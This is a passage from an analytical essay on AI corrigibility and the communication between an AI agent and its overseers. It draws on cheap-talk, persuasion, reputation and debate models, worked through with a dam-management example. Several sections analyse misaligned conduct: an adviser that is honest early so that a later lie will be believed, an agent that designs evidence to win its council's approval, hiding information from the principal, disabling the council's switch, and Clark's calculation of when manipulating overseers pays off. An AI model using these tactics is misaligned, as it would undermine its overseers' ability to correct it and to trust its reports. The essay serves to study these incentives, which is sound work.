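Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that Yudkowsky's example combines fully updated deference with a separate problem, which is that the agent starts with bad beliefs. None of its three hypotheses is the goal that people really have, and no one expects an agent to learn a truth to which it gave zero probability. Suppose instead that the true goal is among the hypotheses. If the agent is right that shutdown would be bad for people, it should carry on. If it is mistaken, a more capable agent should make fewer mistakes. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the bad starting beliefs, which would spoil almost any approach to alignment, and that fully updated deference adds no further problem.

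This is a fair diagnosis, but Neth's objection to the off-switch game applies here too. If deference depends on good starting beliefs, it can't protect against bad ones. Even when the agent is uncertain, the hard part is still finding a learning procedure that gives the right answer once it has all the data. A more capable agent won't correct an error in that procedure, because the procedure determines what the agent counts as a mistake. Uncertainty might still be enough for a while if agents remain far from learning everything they can, or if researchers improve their models of human preferences as quickly as AI systems improve.

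Another reply is that the critics are asking for something no rational learner could do, which is to let people change their minds forever without ever concluding that they are confused or insincere. On this view, people don't need that much deference, because a good reasoner would take well-founded objections seriously. If it saw something that all its hypotheses gave a one-in-a-billion chance, it should suspect that it was missing a hypothesis and look for new ones.

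In the drug example, nine refusals of each drug would be enough, since the agent gives each pair a probability of only 9%. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses already on the list and never adds new ones, so an agent needs another check to notice that all of them are failing. The test by Milli and colleagues is a simple check of this kind, though Carey's example shows that such checks can miss some failures.

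Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* sets a stronger requirement. The agent must allow that its whole formula for learning its goal may be wrong, without treating this as just one more uncertainty to average over. It would have to expect its conclusions to be worse than its programmers' even after taking that expectation into account. Arbital's entry on fully updated deference compares this to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which a person must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and whichever city they choose will be fatal because Death has correctly predicted their choice. Some decision theories can represent this situation, but Yudkowsky doesn't know whether any of them could make an agent corrigible.

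### Preferences that keep changing

The agent runs out of things to learn only if the principal's preferences stay fixed. Suppose the agent is certain that residents would accept flooding the meadow, but each week there is a 1% chance that they change their minds. After three weeks, the chance that they now object is 2.9%, and a perfect answer is worth 50 × 0.029, or about 1.5. If asking lowers the payoff by 1, then for as long as the agent runs the dam, it should ask again before opening the gates whenever its last answer is at least three weeks old.

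*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which the human's preference can change every round and only the human sees it. In each round, the human acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both get the same payoff. The assistant learns how to respond to each human action. Even after it has learned this perfectly, it needs to see the human's action in every round, because the preference may have changed.

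Both sides can use practical algorithms that eventually earn at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. No fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that most theorists believe are different, are the same. The average shortfall from the 63% shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds, or four times as many if the two sides agree on a code beforehand. These results require that the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on what the assistant does.

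People may also still be working out what they want, so there may be no settled preference for the agent to discover yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who chooses repeatedly between options and learns their value only by trying them. A robot helps but sees only the choices, not the rewards. The people who did best alone did not always do best with the robot, because it could give more help to people whose choices revealed more about the rewards.

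In these models, an agent has a lasting reason to observe its principal, but not necessarily to defer to it. The agent at the dam could disable the council's switch and keep watching the town for changes of mind. A more capable agent would also need to ask less often. If it could detect nine out of ten changes by itself, it would need a new answer after 21 weeks instead of three. It would also have less need to wait for the council to deliberate if it could predict the council's conclusion.

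When the principal's preferences change, it is also unclear which version of the principal the agent should defer to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in which Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can know everything about the earlier and later Alice and still not know which to obey. If it serves only her original preferences, it may entrench them and treat her later objections as irrelevant. If it serves whatever she wants at the time, it gains by changing her preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the assistant's objective. Each either rewarded influence that people might not want or was so cautious that in many settings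 the best action was to do nothing.

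## Informing a principal who makes the decision

An agent may consult its principal to give information as well as to get it. When the principal makes the decision, giving information may be the agent's only way to influence it. Suppose the council now sets the reservoir's level for the season and the agent advises it. The agent knows from the forecasts which level would be best for the town. If it wanted that level too, it could simply recommend it. But this agent earns a share of the revenue from the dam's turbines, which run better on a full reservoir, so it always wants the water a little higher than is best for the town. The council knows about this bias but can't check the forecasts.

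Crawford and Sobel's model fits this situation. Let 0 be the lowest water level the council would consider and 1 the highest, ten metres above that. The best level for the town is *t*, which only the agent knows. Before hearing from the agent, the council thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the council chooses a level *y*, its loss is (*y* − *t*)², so it wants to match *t*. The agent's loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)², where *b* is its bias, so it wants the level to be *t* + *b*. A bias of 0.05 means it wants the water half a metre too high.

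### Why the council can't believe an exact figure

If the council believed whatever figure it heard, the agent would report *t* + *b* and get the level it wanted. The council could subtract *b* from every report, but then the agent would add 2*b*. In general, if the council subtracts *d*, the agent's best report is *t* + *b* + *d*, and the council should have subtracted *b* + *d*. No discount is large enough, so exact reports can't be part of an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which each side does the best it can given what the other does.

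The council can still believe something coarser. Suppose the agent says only whether *t* is below or above a cut-off *c*. After "low", the council knows that *t* is somewhere between 0 and *c*, so it chooses the midpoint, *c*/2. After "high", it chooses (1 + *c*)/2. The agent prefers whichever of these levels is closer to *t* + *b*. For it to tell the truth on both sides of the cut-off, it has to be indifferent when *t* is exactly *c*, so *c* + *b* must lie halfway between the two levels:

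$$c+b=\frac12\left(\frac c2+\frac{1+c}2\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad c=\frac12-2b$$

With a bias of 0.05, the cut-off is 0.4. If *t* is 0.38, the agent wants 0.43. Saying "low" leads to 0.2 and saying "high" leads to 0.7. The agent would like to exaggerate slightly, but 0.7 is further from 0.43 than 0.2 is, so it says "low".

The same condition applies at every cut-off when there are more than two ranges. For three neighbouring cut-offs it becomes

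$$t_{j+1}-t_j=(t_j-t_{j-1})+4b$$

so each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare explains where the 4 comes from. If two neighbouring ranges had the same length, an agent at the cut-off between them would always choose the higher one. To make it indifferent, the average of the council's two responses has to rise by *b*, so the higher response has to rise by 2*b*. That response is the midpoint of its range, so the top of the range has to rise by 4*b*. As a result, the agent can be more precise when it recommends a low level, which is the advice that goes against its own interest.

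If the lowest range has length *δ*, then *N* ranges have a total length of *Nδ* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *δ* has to be positive, *N* ranges fit only if

$$b<\frac{1}{2N(N-1)}$$

The bias must be below 1/4 for two ranges, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. Once it reaches 1/4, the agent's messages give the council no information. Sobel and Crawford proved that messages take the form of ranges under much more general preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the part of the proof that shows such equilibria exist and corrected them, so the theorem still holds.

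### What talking is worth to each side

With a bias of 0.05, three ranges fit. Their lengths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the cut-offs are at 0.133 and 0.467, and the council sets the level at 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. Its expected loss is the variance that remains within the ranges. A range of length *ℓ* comes up with probability *ℓ* and has a variance of *ℓ*²/12, so the total is

$$\frac{0.133^3+0.333^3+0.533^3}{12}\approx 0.0159$$

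| | Agent's expected loss | Council's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays silent | 0.0858 | 0.0833 |
| Agent reports one of three ranges | 0.0184 | 0.0159 |
| Agent sets the level itself | 0 | 0.0025 |

Talking reduces the agent's and the council's expected losses by 0.0674 each. The gains are equal because the agent's expected loss in any equilibrium is the council's plus *b*², as Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) point out in *Noisy talk*. The council's choices are right on average whatever the agent says, so the agent can't raise the average level. It can only help the council make smaller errors, which both sides want.

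This holds before the agent has seen the forecast. After seeing it, the agent may sometimes wish the council knew less. If *t* is 0.45, the agent wants 0.5, which an uninformed council would choose, but its honest report leads the council to choose 0.3.

The council would do even better if it let the agent set the level, because a consistent error of half a metre does less harm than choosing from only three rough levels. Whether the council should delegate the decision is a separate question.

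### Differing goals limit the message, not lack of intelligence

None of these formulas contains a term for how clever the agent is. An agent that reasoned ten times as fast, or knew *t* to more decimal places, still couldn't get the council to believe in a fourth range. Reducing the bias would help:

| Bias | Number of ranges | Council's loss after listening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.0833 |
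| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 |

The agent's lead in information does matter, because the effect of its bias depends on how large the bias is relative to the council's uncertainty. If the council could already place *t* within a band of two metres, a bias of half a metre would be a quarter of that band, and the agent could tell it nothing more. With a band of ten metres, the same agent could tell the council which of three ranges contains *t*. So an agent gains more from informing a principal who knows much less than it does, as long as their goals stay equally close. The council is still better off with the two-metre band, where its loss is only 0.0033.

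Even a badly biased agent can be believable on a question where its bias doesn't matter. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh about advice on several matters. Suppose two parts of the dam need repairs, and the right amount to spend on each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent always wants the council to spend much more than the right amount on both, so it can't credibly say how much either needs. But it can credibly say which repair needs more. The council then spends 2/3 on that one and 1/3 on the other. The total is 1 whichever repair the agent names, so a false answer would only send money to the wrong repair. The council's expected loss on each repair falls from 0.0833 to 0.0556, however large the bias.

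Sobel also discusses asking two advisers who both know *t*. If the council questions them separately, acts on their reports when they agree, and picks a level they would both dislike when they disagree, both can do best by telling the truth. Their biases have to be small compared with the range of levels the council might choose, and the scheme fails if they can agree on a story beforehand.

A slightly unreliable channel can help too. In an example by Blume and colleagues, the bias is 0.1, and one message in 126 is garbled and arrives as the lowest report. The council can't tell a garbled message from a real one, so when it hears the lowest report it chooses 0.1, although the true level averages only 0.02 when the agent actually sends that report. This choice is closer to what the agent wants, so the agent is more willing to report low levels. The pair can now use three ranges instead of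 two, and the council's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300 despite the errors. The gain is small, but with enough noise some communication is possible for any bias below 1/2, twice the usual limit.

The agent's intelligence matters again when the problem has less structure than a single water level. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied games with any finite list of states and actions in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the principal can gain anything from listening. Finding even roughly the best equilibrium for the agent is also NP-hard, although it is easy if the principal has only two actions, as in the spillway decision. So two parties might fail to find a useful way of talking even when their goals allow one. A more intelligent agent could search better, but the principal would have to understand the resulting code.

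Communication can also fail because the council ignores every message. The agent then has no reason to make its messages informative, and the council is right to ignore uninformative messages. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it always exists, even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. Sobel and Crawford argued that people would more naturally settle on the most informative equilibrium, which is best for both on average. Babichenko and colleagues mention an experiment consistent with this, in which two reinforcement-learning programs with squared losses like the ones above converged on the equilibrium that was best for both.

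*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) reports laboratory experiments in which people passed on less information as their interests diverged. Their average payoffs were very close to those in the most informative equilibrium, but senders consistently revealed more than the theory predicts. Some of them may have disliked lying, and an agent without that dislike would presumably stay closer to the theory.

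### Claims the council can check

The limits are very different if the agent can back up its claims with evidence. In 1981 Grossman and Milgrom each showed that an informed party who can withhold evidence but can't fake it may end up revealing everything.

Suppose the dam's gates need repairs costing 1, 2, 3 or 4 million, with equal probability. The council wants to pay exactly what they need, and the agent always wants as much money as possible. Cheap talk is useless here, because the agent would make whichever claim brought in the most, so the council pays the average, 2.5 million. Now suppose the agent has inspection records that it can show or keep back. If silence brings in 2.5 million, an agent whose records show a need for 3 or 4 million will produce them. The council can then infer from silence that the repairs need 1 or 2 million, so it will pay 1.5 million. An agent that needs 2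 million will therefore show its records too. Only an agent that needs 1 million has no reason to show its records, so the council knows the cost in every case. Economists call this unravelling.

It also works for the water level, where the agent wants only a little more than is right. If the council treats any vague claim as meaning the lowest level consistent with it, vagueness can never get the agent more than *t*. Since the agent wants *t* + *b*, it does best to prove *t* exactly. Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic Information Transmission with Verifiable Messages*, generalised the original result. When the agent can prove its claims, the council's loss is 0 and the agent's is 0.0025, down from 0.0184 when the agent could only talk. A biased agent therefore has a strong reason to make its claims checkable if it can, even though this leaves it no room to exaggerate.

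The unravelling is complete only if the council knows that the agent has the evidence. Otherwise, the agent may be silent because it has nothing to show. If there is a 50% chance that the inspection records were lost, and only the agent knows whether they were, an agent that needs 1 or 2 million can keep quiet, and the council can't tell whether it is withholding the records or doesn't have them. The council then does best to pay about 2.17 million after silence, and the unravelling stops halfway.

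The council must also be able to tell a proof from a fake. In Sobel's formal version, a message proves a fact if the agent can send it only when the fact is true. A flood model that the council can't follow doesn't meet this condition, because the agent could produce an equally impressive model to support any level. To the council, the model is cheap talk, even if the mathematics is sound. Whether a claim is verifiable thus depends on the abilities of the weaker party. Somebody the council trusts has to be able to check the model, even if the council couldn't build it itself.

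Imperfect checking can deter cheating if cheating is penalized. Suppose the council's engineer catches a forged record with probability *d*, and the council gives a caught forger nothing. An agent that needs 1 million but forges records to claim 4 million expects 4(1 − *d*) million, so it does at least as well by honestly asking for 1 million only if the engineer catches at least three forgeries in four. If the council instead gave a caught forger the minimum of 1 million, the agent would have nothing to lose by forging, and only an engineer who caught every forgery could deter it.

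A capable agent can prove that it is able to do something much more easily than it can convince a worried principal that it can't. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she is at least as good as her performance, but not that she is no better, because the listener may suspect her of playing badly on purpose.

Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses the case between cheap talk and proof, where the agent can lie but incurs a penalty for it. Suppose that overstating the best level by *m* lowers the agent's payoff by *km*², perhaps because of the work needed to make the figures look consistent. The agent then inflates every report by *b*/*k* and the council subtracts *b*/*k*. With a bias of 0.05 and *k* at 0.5, both adjustments are 0.1. The agent would exaggerate more if lying carried no penalty, but here the added penalty would outweigh the extra water. Near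 the top of the scale it runs out of higher figures to report, but Blume and colleagues cite a proof by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani that on a scale with no top, a penalty for lying can let the agent reveal everything.

### Trust over repeated dealings

Even if the council can't check a claim at first, it may find out later whether the advice was good. An agent that expects to advise again then has a reputation to consider, which can make it more honest or less honest.

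In 1985 Joel Sobel modelled an adviser who may be a friend, with the same goals as the principal, or an enemy with opposite goals. The enemy may do best by telling the truth for a while, so that it is believed when a lie will do the most damage. For example, suppose the principal is a council that makes a yes-or-no decision in each of two rounds. The stakes are 1 in the first round and 10 in the second, and the council gains that amount if it decides correctly and loses it otherwise. An enemy gains whatever the council loses. The council thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend, so it follows the advice.

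If the enemy lies at once, it gains 1, but the council finds out and ignores it in the second round. If it tells the truth first, it loses 1 and then gains 10 by lying. So it tells the truth first, as a friend would. The council therefore can't learn from the good advice whether the agent is a friend, and the chance that it is one is still 60%.

If the stakes were reversed, the enemy would lie in the first round, since waiting would mean giving up 10 to gain 1. Good advice would then prove that the agent was a friend. In this example, the enemy builds trust whenever the later stakes are more than twice the earlier ones. A principal can limit its early losses by starting a new agent on small tasks and gradually giving it bigger ones, but a good record on the small tasks may reveal little about how the agent will behave on the big ones.

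Stephen Morris showed in 2001 that reputation can also corrupt an honest adviser. Suppose a biased agent would always tell the council to raise the water, while an honest one reports what its forecast indicates, and the forecast is right 80% of the time. Raising the water is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the council thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or biased. If the agent says "raise it" and turns out to be right, the probability that it is honest falls from 50% to

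$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times1}\approx 44\%$$

because a biased agent was even more likely to say that. If the advice turns out to be wrong, the probability falls to 17%. If the agent says "leave it", the council is sure that it is honest, whatever happens next.

An honest agent cares about this because it wants the council to listen next time. Suppose raising the water gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. When the forecast favours raising it, honest advice is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Next season's decision is riskier because a wrong rise loses twice what a right one gains, so the council will follow advice to raise the water only if it is at least 71% sure that the agent is honest. The chance to be heard then is worth 0.2 times next season's stakes. If those stakes are more than three times this season's, the agent serves the council better by misleading it now,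 saying "leave it" against its own forecast.

If every honest agent avoided saying "raise it", saying it would mark the speaker as biased. Biased agents would then stop saying it too, and the principal would learn nothing from the advice. Morris found that this happens when the agent cares enough about its reputation. The agent in his model wants exactly what the principal wants, so a common payoff doesn't guarantee honest advice if the principal is unsure that the payoff is common.

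Other assumptions give better results. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Olszewski in which the adviser wants to seem truthful, rather than unbiased, and the principal has some information of its own. If the adviser wants to seem truthful strongly enough, it reveals everything. They also describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the adviser speaks only once and may be biased toward higher numbers. An unbiased adviser can then report low values exactly, because a biased one wouldn't want to imitate it.

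### An adviser that may be a friend or an enemy

A principal who can't tell which kind of agent it has can also limit what the agent can talk about. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses this for an AI system that advises on medical treatment. The designer knows from past data what share of patients need the treatment, and chooses which other facts about the patients the AI may see. The AI reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment, and the designer treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need it. Treating a patient is worth 1 if they need it and −1 if they don't, and not treating is worth 0.

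Suppose 40% of patients need the treatment. With no advice, the designer treats nobody and gets a payoff of 0. Now suppose the AI sees a fact that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI says so, and the designer gets 0.4. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but a hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group does and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits the designer's data. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

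The designer can limit the damage by revealing only a fact that picks out a small group. If the fact separates 10% of patients from the other 90%, the AI can't pass off the larger group as mostly needing treatment, because then more than the known 40% of patients would have to need it. At worst, the AI can get the wrong 10% treated, so the payoff lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The same reasoning works for any group smaller than a fifth of patients.

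How much the designer should reveal depends on how far they trust the AI. Suppose the designer weights the best case by the probability *q* that the AI is aligned and the worst case by 1 − *q*. Revealing nothing is then worth 0, revealing a fact that isolates just under a fifth of patients is worth about 0.4*q* − 0.2, and revealing the 40/60 split is worth *q* − 0.6. Revealing nothing is best if *q* is below 1/2, isolating the small group is best if *q* is between 1/2 and 2/3, and revealing the 40/60 split is best if *q* is above 2/3.

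Fudenberg and Liang assume that the hostile AI knows everything, so the limit on the damage holds however capable the AI is. The limit depends on two things the designer knows independently, the overall share of patients who need treatment and the size of each group. The same protection makes an aligned AI less useful, since it may know exactly who needs treatment but have no way to say so. The worst case is also very pessimistic, because it assumes the facts are those that let a lie do the most harm.

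Instead of restricting what the agent can say, the principal can test it. Fudenberg and Liang cite a 2024 model by Chen and colleagues in which the principal gives an AI system many tasks without revealing which are tests. If the system also has imperfect recall, a misaligned system either slips up eventually or behaves well to avoid detection, and with enough tests the principal does as well as if it had known the system's goals from the start. This removes the advantage of Sobel's enemy, which could tell the truth in the first round because it knew the big decision was still to come.

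## Steering the principal's answer instead of hearing it

An agent can keep consulting its principal and accepting the answers, but choose the questions, options or evidence so that the principal gives the answers the agent wants. The principal then no longer decides anything. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) notes that managers with formal sign-off can lose real authority to a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs.

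An agent that steers the principal, unlike one that disengages, keeps the job and whatever the principal supplies. Take the agent that wants a full reservoir because it earns a share of the turbine revenue. Suppose a full reservoir is right for the town only in dry seasons, which make up 30% of seasons, and the council approves one only if it thinks a dry season is at least as likely as a wet one. The agent gains 10 from a season with a full reservoir and would lose 12 in future earnings if it lost the job.

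| Agent's policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Stop dealing with the council | −12 |
| Fill the reservoir without approval and lose the job | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Provide a perfect forecast and accept the decision | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Design the forecasting study to win approval and accept the decision | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

The agent does best with the last policy, although it never lies to the council or disobeys it.

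### Persuading a rational principal

The 60% comes from an example in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but he must by law report the full outcome.

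Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, and with one that always found the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. When it points to guilt, the judge thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely, so she convicts all 60, even though she knows that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

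The investigation is worth nothing to her. She decides 70 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

Bayes' rule limits how far the prosecutor can steer the judge, because her beliefs after the investigation must average to her belief before it. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If her starting probability is *p* and she acts only above a threshold *t*, the prosecutor can get her to act in at most *p*/*t* of cases. A judge who could commit to demanding 90% certainty would convict at most a third of defendants. She would then be right in about 97 cases out of 100, so a principal can gain a lot by asking for stronger evidence than the decision seems to need.

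Kamenica and Gentzkow show that steering always benefits the agent when the principal would otherwise refuse to do what it wants and a small change in her beliefs would not change her mind. Favourable evidence can then win her over, and the agent loses nothing if the evidence is unfavourable, because she would have refused anyway.

The agent also has to know its principal well. Robertson considers a judge who especially dislikes convicting the innocent. If a wrongful conviction is twice as bad for her as a correct decision is good, she needs 75% certainty of guilt to convict, and the prosecutor can get at most 40% of defendants convicted. But if he designs his investigation thinking 50% is enough, she convicts nobody. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's starting probability of guilt. So a capability gap probably helps the agent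 most here if it includes an accurate model of the principal.

The agent must also be unable to hide or alter the result. Otherwise it could report whatever it liked, and a council that knew the agent always wanted a full reservoir would ignore the report.

### A principal who ignores how the agent chose its evidence

The judge takes the prosecutor's motives into account. A principal who doesn't consider why the agent chose each argument is easier to steer. Economists call this mistake selection neglect. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a human who makes this mistake and must answer a question with help from an agent that knows the answer and can find evidence for any claim.

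Each piece of evidence for an answer raises that answer's log odds by 1, or by 1 + *λ* if the answer is true. The human then picks the more likely answer. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the human picks the agent's answer, plus a small *ε* if the human is right.

Suppose there are two answers, the human starts 80% sure of one, and *λ* is 0.1. If the other answer is true and the agent argues for it, the odds against it fall from 4:1 to about 1.3:1. The human still picks the wrong answer, and the agent gets nothing. If the agent instead endorses the answer the human favors, it gets 1. The human is wrong either way, so even an agent that cares somewhat about the human being right gains by saying what the human already believes.

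Limiting the human to the agent's answer removes this motive, because the agent then always gets its 1. But it leaves the human dependent on *ε*, and an agent with a negative *ε* will always give a false answer. More rounds of argument would let an honest agent overcome any starting belief, but they would also help a dishonest agent. Three pieces of evidence raise the human's belief in a false answer from 20% to 83%. A rational human would realise that the agent could have found three arguments for anything, and so would not change their belief.

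Sornwanee also looks at what happens when several agents debate. They name their answers in turn, each having heard the earlier ones. If they disagree, they all present evidence over many rounds, and the human picks the answer that comes out ahead and credits one of the debaters who named it. With two possible answers and small values of *λ* and *ε*, the results depend on whether the number of debaters is odd or even:

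| | Even number | Odd number |
|---|---|---|
| Truth slightly easier to argue for, debaters slightly prefer the human to be wrong | All name the true answer | All name the false answer |
| Truth slightly harder to argue for, debaters slightly prefer the human to be right | All name the false answer | All name the true answer |

The larger side produces more evidence and wins, so the ease of arguing for the truth matters only if the sides are equal. In the first row of the table, two debaters both name the true answer, because one who named the false answer would lose to an opponent who named the true one. With a third debater, the sides can't be equal. If the first two disagree, the third decides who wins and chooses the false answer, which it slightly prefers. The first two foresee this, and neither wants to be the only one defending the truth.

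A principal could use this result only if she knew either how easy the truth was to argue for or which way the debaters leaned. Adding one debater also reverses the outcome. The proof assumes that every debater correctly predicts what all later debaters will do.

### When the answer changes what the agent wants

An agent that learns its goal from the principal may steer the answer even without a hidden aim, because the answer determines what it will want next. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that gives equal odds to two possible goals, making cakes and causing deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask first which goal is right.

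An agent thinks there is a 0.5 chance that causing deaths is right and a 0.5 chance that a different action is right. It can cause three deaths, worth 3 if that is right, or take the other action, worth 1 if that is right. If it doesn't ask which is right, it causes the deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will do whichever it learns is right, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it should ask. But if its designers made it judge its later acts by its present, undecided values, each result counts only half. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 1, which is less than 1.5, so the agent prefers not to ask.

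Fixing that mistake still leaves a problem. Suppose the agent can predict that the principal will answer "cake". Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1, while leaving the question undecided is worth 1.5, so the agent avoids asking. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would be eager to hear "cake" and would give up some utility to make sure it did.

A good reasoner who knew what the answer would be would already believe it. Armstrong turns this into a requirement that for any goal *u*, act *a* and fact *h*,

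$$E\left[P(u\text{ is correct}\mid h,a)\right]=P(u\text{ is correct}\mid h)$$

The agent may expect to learn, but none of its actions may predictably shift the conclusion it expects to reach. An agent that meets this requirement and judges later actions by the values it will hold then gains nothing by manipulating the answer. It still has a reason to ask, because asking helps it make better decisions.

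Armstrong doesn't know how to build such an agent in general. He offers a simpler design that compensates the agent for any change of goal, so that it neither seeks nor resists one. That agent has no reason to steer the answer, but it may also have no reason to preserve the mechanisms people use to correct it.

### Hiding things for the principal's benefit

Some agents control what the principal sees in order to help. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that has exactly the same goal as the human. The assistant interferes when it takes one action even though another available action would have had the same effects and payoff and given the human more information. The paper gives three reasons why even this assistant might interfere.

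One reason for an agent to steer the principal's answer is to pass on what it knows. Suppose a human wants to install some software and sees a list of four versions, but only the assistant knows which one will work on her machine. She has a 25% chance of picking it. If the assistant can't speak to her but can remove the other three from the list, she is certain to pick it. If she also knows that the assistant removes versions that won't work, she learns more from the shorter list than she would have from the full one.

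An assistant may also mislead the human to find out what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two similar computers that don't differ in a feature she cares about much more than the ways they do differ. The assistant can make one of them appear to differ in that feature, watch which she picks, and use what it learns when it later chooses for her. This gives her a false picture of her options, even though it helps the assistant serve her.

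The assistant may also want to spare her a mistake. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. She can learn which is better from a short summary, or also learn by how much from a full manual. If she errs more often when less is at stake, as in the off-switch game with *β* = 1, her expected payoff is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The manual leaves her worse off because she is more careless when she knows the difference is small.

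Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human sees if the human responds optimally. If the two can communicate everything freely, they also don't need interference to share knowledge or learn preferences. So an agent that could easily have told its principal something, but hid other things from her instead, deserves suspicion. This test gets weaker as the capability gap grows. Emmons and colleagues expect that in practice the two sides will sometimes fail to understand each other. That gives a well-meaning agent an honest reason to filter what the principal sees, which an agent trying to steer her can use as an excuse.

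In one simulation, a human chose among five products, and she and an assistant could each see things the other couldn't. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the products so that she could only choose the fifth, even though the assistant had less information than she did.

### Why a benevolent goal may not protect the override

Clark argues that an agent could want to steer its overseers even if its goal were everyone's welfare. Such a goal rules out getting rid of people, but the agent could still make those who can stop it less likely to do so, because that need not hurt anybody.

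The argument applies to a settled agent, one that sees no benefit in being overridden. Let *d* be what the agent expects to lose from overrides, as a share of everything the goal could achieve. Suppose steering works with probability *q* and then recovers *Δ* of that loss, takes effort worth *c*, and with probability *p* provokes an override that loses *d*′. Leaving aside any loss from having less capable overseers afterwards, the net gain is

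$$N=q\Delta-c-p(d'-d)$$

Clark doesn't estimate *N*, because nobody has measured the quantities in it, but invented numbers show how it works. If there is a 10% chance of an override that would lose a fifth of the goal, *d* is 0.02. If *q* is 0.6, *Δ* is 0.015, *c* is 0.001, *p* is 0.02 and *d*′ is 0.2, then *N* is 0.0044, or 0.44% of the goal.

A goal that adds up everyone's welfare counts the harm to the overseers whom the agent manipulates, but that harm is far too small to deter the agent. Clark puts the number of overseers at roughly 20,000 out of 8.1 billion people. If what the goal could achieve is as large as the population's total welfare, destroying all of the overseers' welfare would reduce it by only about 0.00025%. The risk of discovery matters much more, since in this example steering is no longer worthwhile once it provokes an override more than about 4.4% of the time.

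Some benevolent goals would stop the agent from manipulating its overseers, even if there are only a few of them. Such a goal might treat the overseers' free judgement as something the agent must never violate, or count it as a loss to everyone when their overseers no longer really decide. Having to manipulate much of the public would also count as a large loss under the goal.

Clark makes an exception for an agent that is unsure of its goal and regards people's decisions as good evidence about it. That agent wants to keep the override working, as in the off-switch game. An agent that is sure of its goal but expects to make mistakes would also lose something by persuading its overseers never to intervene, because they would no longer catch its errors. Clark only conjectures that trained AI systems will tend to be settled on their goals, so the argument identifies an incentive that some agents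 would have but doesn't show how common those agents are.

Overseers may also intervene less because they have watched the agent closely and found it reliable. Clark calls this trust, and uses "capture" for cases where the agent has degraded their information, their options or their ability to coordinate. The two can look the same from outside, but they differ in whether the agent would gain by changing what the overseers see without changing what it does. If the agent becomes too capable for them to judge its conduct at all, they can no longer have informed trust in it, even if it never deceives them.

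### How persuasive AI systems are

Current AI systems persuade people better than skilled humans do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations that AI systems and human persuaders held with 6,923 people. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000, moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

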